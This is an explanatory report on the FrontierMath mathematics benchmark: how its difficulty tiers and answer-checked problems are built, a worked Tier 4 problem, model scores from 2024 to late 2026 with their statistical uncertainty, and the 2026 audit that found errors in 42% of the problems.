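# FrontierMath's difficulty tiers as a measure of research-level mathematical ability

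## What FrontierMath is and how its tiers are defined

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred hard mathematics problems for comparing AI models. All but twelve sample problems are unpublished. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures progress in AI, built the benchmark with funding from OpenAI. Every problem has one exact answer, so a program can grade the responses. The problems fall into four tiers of difficulty. Tiers 1–3, the base set, range from undergraduate level to advanced graduate level. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in 2025, contains problems on the scale of a short research project.

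When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of it. By autumn 2026, the best models solved more than 90% of Tier 4, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture by Yang-Hui He, who helped write that tier. How well these scores measure research ability depends on what the problems require and how much of a solver's work the marking takes into account.

### Why Epoch AI made a new test

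By late 2024, top models scored above 90% on both GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Researchers call such benchmarks saturated because the scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish one strong model from another. Google DeepMind's systems had also just scored 28 out of 42 points on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a silver medal. Yang-Hui He describes FrontierMath as a direct response to that result. The organizers wanted to know how AI systems that could solve clever school problems would do on advanced mathematics.

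Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced the test in *FrontierMath* on November 8, 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had worked on it, including professors, Olympiad question writers and Fields medalists. Epoch AI gave six models ample thinking time and a Python environment, and none scored above 2%.

Two Fields medalists looked at some of the research-level problems before launch. Terence Tao thought that, in the near term and without a real expert in the area, the way to solve them was to pair a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, with an AI and some algebra software. Timothy Gowers said he had no idea how to solve the ones he saw, and that none were really in his area. His remark is at least as much about specialization as about depth, though launch coverage tends to treat such remarks as evidence of depth. A problem can baffle a great mathematician from a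 neighboring field and be fairly routine for someone who has read the relevant papers. Specialization may be less of an obstacle for language models, since their training covers papers from across fields.

### What a problem has to be

A FrontierMath problem must be new and unpublished, and a program must be able to check its answer exactly. The answer can be an integer, a matrix, or a symbolic expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The chance of guessing it without doing the mathematics must be below 1%, so in practice problem writers tend to choose answers that are very large numbers or complicated objects. Yang-Hui He recalls that a Tier 4 answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits, but Epoch AI's own list allows other types of answer.

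The guessing rule is meant to prevent lucky guesses, but more importantly to prevent what mathematicians jokingly call engineer's induction, which is computing a few small cases, spotting the pattern and extrapolating without finding out why it holds. Reviewers checked each problem for such shortcuts, as well as for correctness, ambiguity and its difficulty rating. A second review of a random subsample found that about 1 in 20 problems needed correcting, but a 2026 audit found errors in 42% of the whole set.

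*FrontierMath* (vEnhance, 2024), a blog post by the Olympiad grader Evan Chen, compares the benchmark's rules with those of a school competition. A good Olympiad problem requires a creative idea, needs little calculation once the idea is there, and relies on no specialist knowledge, because the contestant has only pencil and paper. FrontierMath problems also require a creative idea, but they can involve heavy computation and obscure theory because they are written for a solver with a computer and a library.

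That reversal makes short answers workable. Olympiad answers, where they exist, are often easy to guess and hard to prove, so somebody has to read the proof. If the solver has a computer, the problem's author can instead ask for a quantity that the solver can only get by running a correct algorithm. Chen describes this as implementing an algorithm instead of writing a proof. He thought it an imperfect but serious substitute, and found the organizers "pretty ruthless" about throwing out guessable problems.

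Contributors seem to have applied the rule against guessable answers unevenly. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay from early 2025, a contributor who wrote one of the public problems said that guessability varies greatly across the set. He had treated it as a critical constraint when designing his own problems, but another contributor, Daniel Litt, had said that he never fully took in the requirement.

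This format lets Epoch AI run hundreds of problems on each new model, because nobody has to read the answers. First Proof, a project that does ask for proofs, issues its problems in batches of ten because checking the proofs takes so much expert time.

### The four tiers

When Epoch AI assembled the base set, it asked each problem's author to give it three ratings from 1 to 5, for the background knowledge, precision of execution, and creativity it demands. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes these ratings and calls the tier an overall judgment of difficulty.

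Epoch AI is unsure how well the benchmark tests creativity, because knowledge and creativity can substitute for each other. A solver who knows more of the literature has to invent less, and the techniques a problem needs are often already in print, even when the problem's author believes otherwise. One contributor was sure that the formula behind his problem appeared nowhere in the literature, but an AI model found it in slides he had written and forgotten. A creativity rating of 5 may therefore reflect how inventive the author had to be, which is a poor guide to how inventive a very well-read solver has to be.

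Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the base set as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as "research-level mathematics." Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting* divides the base set into undergraduate problems in Tier 1, graduate problems in Tier 2 and research-level problems in Tier 3. Yang-Hui He places the whole base set lower, at the level of advanced undergraduates and beginning graduate students. He compares it to the Putnam, the main North American undergraduate competition, and the level above that. People who know the benchmark well therefore place the top of Tier 3 anywhere from the first years of graduate school to the start of a research career.

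| Set | Intended solver | Problems in v1 | Problems in v2 | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | Undergraduate to advanced graduate student | 300 | 295 | 10 |
| Tier 4 | Research mathematician | 50 | 43 | 2 |

In this report, v1 is the dataset before June 12, 2026, and v2 is the corrected version released that day. Scores on the two are not comparable. Epoch AI computes its published scores on the private set, which consists of the problems it has not released. In v2, that includes 285 problems from the base set and 41 from Tier 4. Each Tier 4 problem is therefore worth about 2.4 percentage points, so a gap of one or two problems between models means very little.

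Estimates of how long the problems take people vary even more than the labels do. The launch announcement estimated hours or days for a specialist, while Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives weeks for the top tier. Bartosz Naskręcki of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, who wrote for Tier 4, told Research in Poland (2025) that even a mathematician with a doctorate would need at least a month to devise an approach. All of these estimates come from people who built the test, and an author who has spent years on a technique will have trouble judging how long someone unfamiliar with it would need to find it.

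### How mathematicians wrote Tier 4

Epoch AI commissioned Tier 4, a harder set of problems, because AI models improved on the base set faster than anyone had expected. Yang-Hui He recalls that people at launch thought the models would not get past 5% for years, but within months they scored 10 to 25%. Epoch AI concluded the project with its *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* in Berkeley, California, on May 17 and 18, 2025.

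Yang-Hui He, one of the thirty mathematicians Epoch AI flew in, described the task as inventing the kind of problem that a professional would work on, or would give to a collaborator, an advanced postdoc or an exceptionally gifted graduate student. Epoch AI had asked each participant to bring a problem that tested mastery of a technique from their own research. At the meeting, participants compared designs with the colleagues nearest to their field and tried to strengthen the problems against the strategies that AI models were then using. A panel of judges assessed these problems and others from earlier in the project, and picked a winner based on originality, depth of solution, and how long it seemed likely to remain unsolved by AI models.

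According to Live Science, the participants worked in groups of six to write problems that o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, could not solve, and an author earned $7,500 for each one. They had signed an agreement to discuss the problems only over the messaging app Signal, because email might end up in a model's training data. Progress was slow. On the Saturday, the number theorist Ken Ono, one of the judges, gave the model a question that he considered a good PhD-level problem. It spent two minutes on the literature, worked through a simplified version first, and answered the full question correctly within about ten minutes. By the end of the weekend, the group had ten problems that o4-mini could not solve.

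Naskręcki's contribution is an example of the problems that survived. He was told to make the answer a very large number, and the written solution, which he calls "my buried scientific work," runs to 13 dense pages.

Some of the low scores on Tier 4 in mid-2025 result from paying for problems that o4-mini failed. A problem that o4-mini fails isn't necessarily deep. It might only be long, or depend on a convention that few people use. This selection method also lets in problems whose official answers are wrong, since no correct solution will match them.

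### One evaluation, from prompt to score

Epoch AI runs each model inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and enforces the limits. The scaffold sends the same prompt for every problem, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* prints in full. The prompt sets out the rules and advises the model to plan first, summarize occasionally, and check before submitting. It ends with the problem and the required answer type, such as a Python integer.

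The model can now think in text and run Python code. Each run can last up to 30 seconds on ordinary hardware and returns only what the code prints. Nothing carries over between runs, so the model must import its libraries and define its variables again each time. The libraries cover symbolic algebra, high-precision arithmetic, graphs, finite fields and p-adic numbers. They don't include the large computer algebra systems that number theorists rely on, such as Magma and PARI, so the model may have to write a program from scratch for something a human specialist could do with one command.

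The budget counts every token, or word fragment, that a model reads or writes. Once a model has used 660,000 tokens, the scaffold forces it to submit an answer in its next message. At 1,000,000 tokens, the conversation ends whether or not the model has answered. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI raised both limits tenfold on November 13, 2025, because models kept running out of tokens. Epoch AI then reran only a selection of recent, strong models.

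The model answers by submitting code for a function named answer(), which takes no input and must return an object of the right type within 30 seconds. The grader runs the function and checks the result against the author's solution. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns nothing. The prompt asks the model to explain its reasoning first, but the explanation does not affect the score.

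This kind of grader is reliable only if the author's answer is correct. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a mistake in the wording of one of its public problems. Several models had solved the problem as printed but received no credit.

Epoch AI produced some published scores by hand. In 2025 a few of the most expensive models were available only as web apps, so staff pasted in the problems and judged the replies themselves. Those apps could search the web, which Epoch AI allows because the problems are not online and looking up papers is a normal part of mathematics.

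### How a research question becomes one integer

One of the public Tier 4 problems, which Yang-Hui He reproduces, is by Ken Ono. It concerns two functions of a complex number $z$. With $q = e^{2\pi i z}$, they are

$$F = 1+\sum_{n\ge 1}\frac{q^{n^2}}{(1+q)^2(1+q^2)^2\cdots(1+q^n)^2}, \qquad G=\prod_{n\ge 1}\frac{(1-q^n)(1-q^{2n-1})}{1+q^n}.$$

The problem first fixes two primes. The prime $\ell_1$ is the smallest that meets four conditions:

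- $-\ell_1$ is the discriminant of the number field $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt{-\ell_1})$.
- The class number of that field, which measures how badly unique factorization fails there, is a prime $\ell_2 \ge 5$.
- The powers of $\ell_2$ run through every nonzero remainder modulo $\ell_1$.
- The curve $Y^2=X^3-\ell_1^2X$ has just four rational points, counting the one at infinity.

The solver then lets $z$ approach $\ell_1/4\ell_2$ from above and finds the limit $\alpha$ of $F-G+F/G-G/F$. If $P$ is the minimal polynomial of $\alpha$ (the simplest polynomial with rational coefficients that has $\alpha$ as a root) and $d$ is the degree of its splitting field, the answer is

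$$\Omega=\frac{\bigl(P(\ell_1)+P(\ell_2)\bigr)^{\ell_2-1}}{d}.$$

Yang-Hui He remarks that this is unreadable to most mathematicians. Someone with the right background can solve it quickly. Known results about the curve rule out every prime that leaves remainder 7 when divided by 8 and allow every prime that leaves remainder 3. The first primes in the second group with a suitable class number are 131, 179 and 227. All three have class number 5, but only 227 satisfies the condition on powers. So $\ell_1=227$, $\ell_2=5$, and $z$ approaches $227/20$.

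The function $F$ is one of the "mock theta functions" that Srinivasa Ramanujan described in his last letter to G. H. Hardy, in 1920, and $G$ is a better-behaved companion. Near $227/20$ both grow without bound, but their difference stays finite. The ratios $F/G$ and $G/F$ therefore both tend to 1 and cancel, which makes half of the expression a decoy. For the difference, Ono published an exact formula in 2013 together with Amanda Folsom and Robert Rhoades. In this case it gives

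$$\alpha=-4\sum_{n=0}^{9}\zeta^{\,n+1}\prod_{j=1}^{n}(1+\zeta^{j})^2,\qquad \zeta=e^{2\pi i\cdot 227/20}.$$

What remains is algebra that a computer does in moments, and out comes an integer of some seventy digits.

The problem contains a good research question about how a mock theta function behaves near the points where it blows up. The primes and the final formula have little to do with that question. They seem to be there to make the answer unique, large and impossible to guess, and they do that well. But a solver who knows the 2013 formula and substitutes into it gets the same credit as one who derives it. So does a solver who computes $F-G$ to very high precision close to $227/20$ and recognizes the algebraic number numerically, without proving anything.

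Models do take such routes. One public problem from the base set, slightly easier than the private ones, depends on a published formula about a way of sorting permutations. Epoch AI observed Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a Google model, solve it sometimes by recalling the formula, while crediting the wrong paper, and sometimes by extrapolating from small cases. Its attempts to derive the formula succeeded only when it extrapolated. The private problems are designed to be harder to solve in these ways.

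The larger loss in Ono's problem may be that the statement includes $G$, so the solver doesn't have to find it. Ramanujan discovered that such a companion exists and that subtracting it from $F$ leaves a better-behaved function. Somebody also had to decide that the difference was worth studying. This part of the work is already done when a piece of research becomes a FrontierMath problem.

In another way, the format is harsher than research. An answer with an arithmetic slip in the class number or the last exponent gets no credit, whereas a colleague would have pointed out the slip. A model can therefore fail a problem even when much of its mathematics is correct.

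### Two readings of a high score

Suppose a model answers nearly all of Tier 4 correctly. One explanation is that the skill it gained on checkable problems transfers to the kind of problems researchers face. Yang-Hui He holds a strong version of this view. He concludes from scores around 90% that AI can now solve the generic research problem, in any branch of mathematics, nine times out of ten, provided that the problem is well defined. This is a major condition, since getting a problem well defined often takes months. Naskręcki, speaking in September 2025, expected a model that saturated the test to be "a truly good mathematician," though he doubted that it could create new concepts.

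The other explanation is familiarity with the style of problem. On this account, the skill is specific to closed questions with one exact answer and may not transfer to other kinds of problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argued this early. Its author had helped select problems for competitions with numerical answers and found it surprisingly hard to make creative ones. In the AIME, an American contest in which every answer is an integer, the main idea is nearly always obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and the difficulty lies in calculating correctly. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems were essentially like this.

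As evidence, he cited OpenAI's o3-mini, which the company reported had scored 32% on FrontierMath but which, as far as he knew, could not solve a single recent IMO problem. Elliot Glazer, the benchmark's lead mathematician, had expected the related model o3 to win an easy IMO gold medal because it had scored 25% on FrontierMath. The comparison of o3-mini's results was not quite fair, because OpenAI's test gave the model far more reasoning time than the public version had. It was also soon outdated, as newer models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal scores at the IMO that same summer, with written proofs. Still, for at least one generation of models, a respectable FrontierMath score went along with very weak proofs.

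If transfer explains the gains, a model that starts solving problems in higher tiers should improve at about the same time on very different work, such as open problems and proofs that experts read line by line. Mathematicians who read its Tier 4 solutions should mostly find the idea the problem's author had in mind, or a better one. If familiarity explains the gains, they should shrink when the form of the problems changes, even at the same level of difficulty. The solutions should rely on recalled formulas and extrapolated patterns, and the last problems to be solved should be those where neither is available.

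Familiarity with a style is also different from contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test problems or close copies of them. A model that had memorized answers would do worse on problems its developer has never seen, while one that had only become very good at this kind of question would do just as well, because the same people wrote the unseen problems to the same rules.

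## Scores from 2024 to late 2026

In November 2024, the best models scored under 2%. A month later, OpenAI demonstrated its reasoning model o3, which had solved slightly over 25% of the problems (Fortune, 2025). At the end of January, OpenAI (2025) reported 32% for the smaller o3-mini. Epoch AI's measurements rose more slowly. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the released version of o3 scored about 10% in April 2025. GPT-5, released that August, solved 29% in a single run, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. In December, OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported 40% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

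Scores on Tier 4 started lower. GPT-5 Pro set a record in October 2025 by solving 6 of the 48 private problems, or 13%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then reached 19%, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems, or 31%, in January 2026 (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 38% on Tier 4 and 50% on the base set (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). The highest v1 score on Tier 4 is 48%, or 23 problems, which *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) reports for a Google DeepMind system that coordinates a team of AI agents.

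Epoch AI replaced v1 with the corrected v2 on June 12, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 of v2, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, later gave that model's Tier 4 score as 97.6%, or 40 of 41 problems. A leaderboard site that reproduces rows from Epoch AI's data file lists the same score from a run that began on August 30. It also lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100%, from a run that began on September 29.

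| Version | Date | System | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Nov 2024 | Six models at launch | under 2% | – | Epoch AI |
| v1 | Dec 2024 | o3, prerelease | 25% | – | OpenAI |
| v1 | Jan 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 32% | – | OpenAI |
| v1 | Early 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 11% | – | Epoch AI |
| v1 | Apr 2025 | o3, as released | about 10% | – | Epoch AI |
| v1 | Apr 2025 | o4-mini | 15–19% | – | Epoch AI |
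| v1 | Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | – | 2% | Epoch AI |
| v1 | Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 29% | – | Epoch AI |
| v1 | Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | Epoch AI |
| v1 | Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | Epoch AI |
| v1 | Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 40% | – | OpenAI |
| v1 | Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% | Epoch AI |
| v1 | Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | Epoch AI |
| v1 | Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 52% | 40% | Not recorded |
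| v1 | Spring 2026 | AI co-mathematician | – | 48% | Google DeepMind |
| v2 | Jun 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 19.5% | Epoch AI |
| v2 | Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | about 75% | Epoch AI |
| v2 | Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | Epoch AI |
| v2 | Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 83% | OpenAI |
| v2 | Aug 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% | Epoch AI, OpenAI |
| v2 | Sep 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 87.8% | Epoch AI, OpenAI |
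| v2 | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | – | 90.0% | Epoch AI |
| v2 | Sep 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 95.0% | Epoch AI |
| v2 | Sep 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 100% | Epoch AI |
| v2 | Oct 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | – | 78.0% | Epoch AI |

Dates are those of the test, the announcement or the model's release.

Scores jumped in the middle of 2026 partly because Epoch AI corrected the problems for v2 and partly because it tested newer models. The fairest way to measure progress is to compare scores within v2. On the day v2 came out, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro, a model from 2025, on the corrected Tier 4, and it solved 8 of 41 problems. In the run that began in late September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41.

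### OpenAI's o3 figures and Epoch AI's

The early scores that OpenAI reported in the table, 25% for o3 and 32% for o3-mini, are well above the roughly 10% and 11% that Epoch AI later measured. Both of OpenAI's announcements also included a second score, at or below 10%, that drew less attention.

OpenAI's o3-mini announcement reports results from two tests that readers could easily confuse. The chart shows results without any tools. The text below it covers a test in which o3-mini, at high reasoning effort, was prompted to use a Python tool. In that test, the model solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt, including more than 28% of those in the hardest of the three tiers. OpenAI called these numbers provisional.

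Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's tests. It says its scores may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a more powerful scaffold, gave the model more computing time, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI's results may come from the 180 problems that existed in November 2024, while Epoch AI used 290. Crouse adds that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of o3.

The change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 32% on 180 problems means about 58 correct answers. Even if all 180 stayed in the larger set and o3-mini failed all 110 others, it would have scored 58 out of 290, or 20%, but Epoch AI measured 11%. The same calculation for o3 lowers 25% to about 16%, compared with a measured 10%. Something about the model or the way OpenAI ran it must account for the rest.

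o3-mini's high score was probably due mostly to reasoning time. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI had the transcripts of the high-scoring run and described them as extremely long. The model used the extra length for questioning its own reasoning, and was fairly good at catching mistakes and backtracking until it settled on an approach. Glazer knew of no way for the public to get that level of performance from o3-mini.

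The 32% score was for a system that nobody outside OpenAI could use, while the 11% score was for the released product. Both are reasonable to measure. OpenAI's 32% was also a decent preview of later results, because Gemini 3 Pro passed it in Epoch AI's own test less than ten months later. But a chart that joins OpenAI's 25% in December 2024 to Epoch AI's 10% in April 2025 would show a decline that never happened. The separate dispute about how OpenAI announced o3's score concerns its funding of the benchmark.

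### Why one model can have several scores

Two versions of a model released together can also score differently because one uses more computing time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" effort setting scored 17% on Tier 4 (8 problems), while GPT-5.2 Pro, a compute-intensive version, scored 31% (15 problems). Epoch AI also tested the two versions differently. Its software kept timing out on GPT-5.2 Pro, so staff had to enter the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website.

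Higher effort doesn't always improve scores. In Epoch AI's data file, GPT-6 Astra got its best Tier 4 result at medium effort. OpenAI also reports each model's highest score at any effort. Picking the best of several runs raises the score because the best run tends to be a lucky one. If five settings were equally good and luck moved each run by about three points, the best of the five would be roughly 3.5 points above the model's typical score, or one or two problems on a set of 41.

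Part of the rise after November 2025 could come from Epoch AI's tenfold increase in token limits that month, since many older scores still date from before the change. Slight evidence suggests that the old limits mattered little for GPT-5 Pro. When Epoch AI tested it in October 2025, the model solved six problems on the usual scaffold and six in the web app, which had search and wasn't subject to the scaffold's token limit.

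GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of those two runs, but only four were the same. Identical scores may therefore hide a fair amount of change in which problems a model solves, some of it from search and some from luck.

Search probably matters more when the needed result is in an obscure paper. In Epoch AI's comparison on Tiers 1–3, ChatGPT Agent was the only system with web access, and it solved 14 problems that no other model did. It also differed from the others in other ways, so search may not account for all 14. Still, a score without search may understate what a model could do for a mathematician who gives it internet access.

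Google DeepMind's co-mathematician had the most generous setup. A coordinating agent divides a project among parallel workstreams, whose agents search the literature, write programs, attempt proofs and review the results. The system can run code in parallel on separate cloud machines, whereas Epoch AI's scaffold cuts off each Python run after 30 seconds. The system also had no cap on compute, while Epoch AI's budget is a million tokens per problem, which would cost at most about $50 at GPT-6 Astra's output price.

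Zheng and colleagues built the co-mathematician on standard commercial Gemini models with no special training, so its 48% score reflects how the models were organized as well as the models themselves. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 19% on Epoch AI's scaffold, but the co-mathematician used a later generation of Gemini, so the 29-point difference can't all be credited to teamwork and extra compute. The comparison with GPT-5.5 Pro, which solved 19 problems to the co-mathematician's 23, is similarly hard to interpret because it is between a single model and a team with no compute limit.

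Server failures cause some of the variation in scores. When a model's servers have failed on repeated attempts, Epoch AI has usually marked the problem wrong. It did this for 3 of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 Tier 4 problems, after at least ten retries on each. The model solved 9 of the other 45, so without the failures its score would probably have been 20% instead of 19%, and at most 25%. On the base set, 10 failures out of 290 problems lowered its score by about one percentage point.

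In July 2025, network errors affected 8 of the 48 problems given to xAI's Grok 4. On xAI's recommendation, the scaffold also capped each response at 128,000 tokens. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a published score of 2%. Solving all eight affected problems as well would have raised the score to 19%, but that was unlikely for a model that solved only one of the other 40. DeepSeek-V3.2 had so many failures that Epoch AI scored it on a random sample of 100 base-set problems, which made the uncertainty about 1.7 times as large as it would have been with all 290.

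A few of the newest scores also seem to leave out one problem. Claude Opus 5.5's 95.0% and GPT-6 Sol's 90.0% aren't possible on 41 problems, where the nearest scores are 95.1% and 90.2%. They match 38 and 36 correct answers out of 40, which suggests that one problem went unscored in each run.

Correcting errors in the benchmark can also change old scores. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem. Regrading credited five models with solving it, including GPT-5 Pro, whose score would rise from 13% to 15%. Epoch AI also corrected an error in the statement of a second problem and reran it on every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it. On a set of 48, two problems are worth about four percentage points, as much as many of the score gaps reported in headlines.

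### How much is chance

Even a test with no technical faults has sampling error. The 48 problems in Tier 4 are a small selection from all the problems of this kind that mathematicians could have written, and a different selection would have given a different score. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems, the standard error of that share, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is

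$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, or 12.5%, with a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. Two standard errors either side gives a range of about 3% to 22%. Scores on the base set are much more precise because it has six times as many problems. Gemini 3 Pro's 38% on the base set has a standard error of about 3 points, compared with almost 6 for its 19% on Tier 4.

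GPT-5 Pro took the Tier 4 record by beating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem, a lead that Epoch AI noted was not statistically significant. Epoch AI called the later rise from 19% to 31% a substantial jump, but it amounts to only six problems, so it is less certain than that description suggests. If the two scores came from separate sets of problems, the standard error of the 12.5-point difference would be almost 9 points.

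GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro took the same test, so comparing them problem by problem is fairer than treating their scores as independent. Suppose GPT-5.2 Pro solved everything that Gemini 3 Pro did plus six more. If the models were equally good, all six would go to the same model only about 3% of the time. Any problem that only Gemini 3 Pro solved would weaken the case that GPT-5.2 Pro is better. The evidence for the longer trend is much stronger. From GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro, the score rose from 6 problems to 18, a difference of about three standard errors even when the scores are treated as independent.

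Near 100%, the simple formula breaks down. For GPT-6 Astra's 40 out of 41, it gives a standard error of 2.4 points and a range that goes up to 102%. The Wilson interval, a standard replacement, avoids this. With $\hat p$ for the observed share and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For $\hat p=40/41$ and $n=41$, this gives an interval from 87.4% to 99.6%. A model with one wrong answer on Tier 4 might therefore fail about one in eight new problems of a similar kind. GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score reduces the uncertainty only slightly, since the interval for 41 out of 41 still starts at about 91%.

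The rankings among the leading models are just as uncertain. GPT-6 Astra solved four more problems than Claude Fable 5. In the case most favorable to Astra, it solved every problem that Fable 5 did and four others. Even then, if the models were equally able, a four-to-nothing split in either direction would occur by chance one time in eight. The gap is too small to show which model is better at mathematics, even on this kind of problem.

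These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from which problems happened to be included. They are calculated as if the problems were a random sample, even though Epoch AI recruited particular mathematicians and, for part of Tier 4, selected for problems that o4-mini failed. The intervals also don't account for wrong answer keys, differences in scaffold, or the possibility that the set doesn't represent research mathematics as a whole.

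### Saturation at the top

OpenAI's announcement says that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" Tier 4, and the tier is saturated for the strongest models. A single wrong answer may come from a real gap in ability, a careless slip or a remaining fault in the problem, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. GPT-6.1 Sol has already had a perfect run, so no later model can score higher, even if it is much better.

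The set still separates models below the top. Among the runs that began between August and October 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max scored 46.3%, Mistral Large 4 scored 26.8% and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 17.1%. Newer versions didn't always do better. Grok 4.6 had scored 31.7% a month before Grok 4.7, and the September version of Qwen3.8 Max fell to 34.1%. Google's cheaper Flash models went from 22.0% to 36.6% and back to 22.0% over three releases. Some of this could be noise, since the set has 41 problems, but the table shows a steady climb partly because it lists only the record holders, and a list of every model tested would be far more uneven.

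### What a rising score can establish

The scores are good evidence that the best models became far better at solving FrontierMath problems. The rise within v2 from 8 problems solved to 41 is much too large to be sampling error, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models that score far above GPT-5 Pro. Because the models can use Python, the scores reflect mathematical ability with access to computational tools, as Our World in Data notes.

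It is harder to tell how much ability increased, because the rise in scores also depends on how widely the problems vary in difficulty. If most Tier 4 problems are similarly difficult, a modest improvement can take a model from solving a few to solving nearly all of them, but if their difficulty varies widely, the same rise requires a much larger improvement. Selecting problems that o4-mini failed may have narrowed the range somewhat by removing the easier ones. A ten-point gain at the bottom of the scale need not represent the same progress as a ten-point gain at the top.

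A model that leads on FrontierMath can trail on other benchmarks. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-6 Astra scores about ten points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on Tier 4, but about eight points lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, when both can use tools.

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.2's results, it described improvements on benchmarks like FrontierMath as evidence of "not a narrow skill" but of stronger general reasoning that carries over into scientific work. The score of 40% can't settle whether that is true, because familiarity with the style of problem would also have raised it. OpenAI's announcement offers better support in a case study, in which GPT-5.2 Pro proved an open result in statistical learning theory without being given an outline, and experts then checked the proof. However, a single success doesn't show how often the model fails at such work.

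## The 2026 audit that found errors in 42% of the problems

In 2026, Epoch AI found that 42% of the FrontierMath problems had an error in the wording, the official answer or the grading program. The errors made v1 scores too low, by much more for some models than for others.

### From 1 in 20 to 42%

At launch, Besiroglu and colleagues reported an error rate of about 1 in 20 from their second review of a subsample. They called this comparable to the error rate of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and planned to expand the expert review and pay larger rewards for reports of mistakes.

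Almost a year later, the estimate had barely changed. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) put the error rate at the original release at 7% and reported known uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. To be safe, Epoch AI assumed a 10% error rate when estimating how many problems were out of the models' reach.

On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid, and promised new scores after a thorough human review. It released the corrected dataset, v2, a month later. Epoch AI's changelog gives the numbers of corrections and removals:

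| Set | Problems in v1 | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Problems in v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

After human checking, the total was 147 faulty problems, about 30 more than the AI review had flagged by mid-May, when it had marked a third of the problems as faulty. The AI review was still under way then, so the extra problems could have come from its later stages or from the human reviewers.

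Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the day of the release, calls the errors "small but critical." That fits the base set, where Epoch AI could repair 96% of the faulty problems, but in Tier 4 it repaired only 12 of 19 and dropped the rest. Tier 4 solutions can run to a dozen dense pages on a narrow subject, so few people besides the problem's author may be able to work out the right answer.

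### What was wrong with the problems

Epoch AI separates errors into ambiguous problem statements, mistakes in the answer key, and faults in the script that checks a model's answer. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), which looked for invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, uses the same categories. The changelog doesn't sort the 147 problems into these categories, but the three errors Epoch AI fixed in January 2026 show how such errors can affect scores.

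Epoch AI found the two Tier 4 errors, a faulty grader and a misstated problem, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro by hand. The grader was easier to fix because Epoch only had to regrade the old answers, whereas the misstated problem required new runs. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* gives a simple example of a faulty grader, one that accepts "4" but not "4.00".

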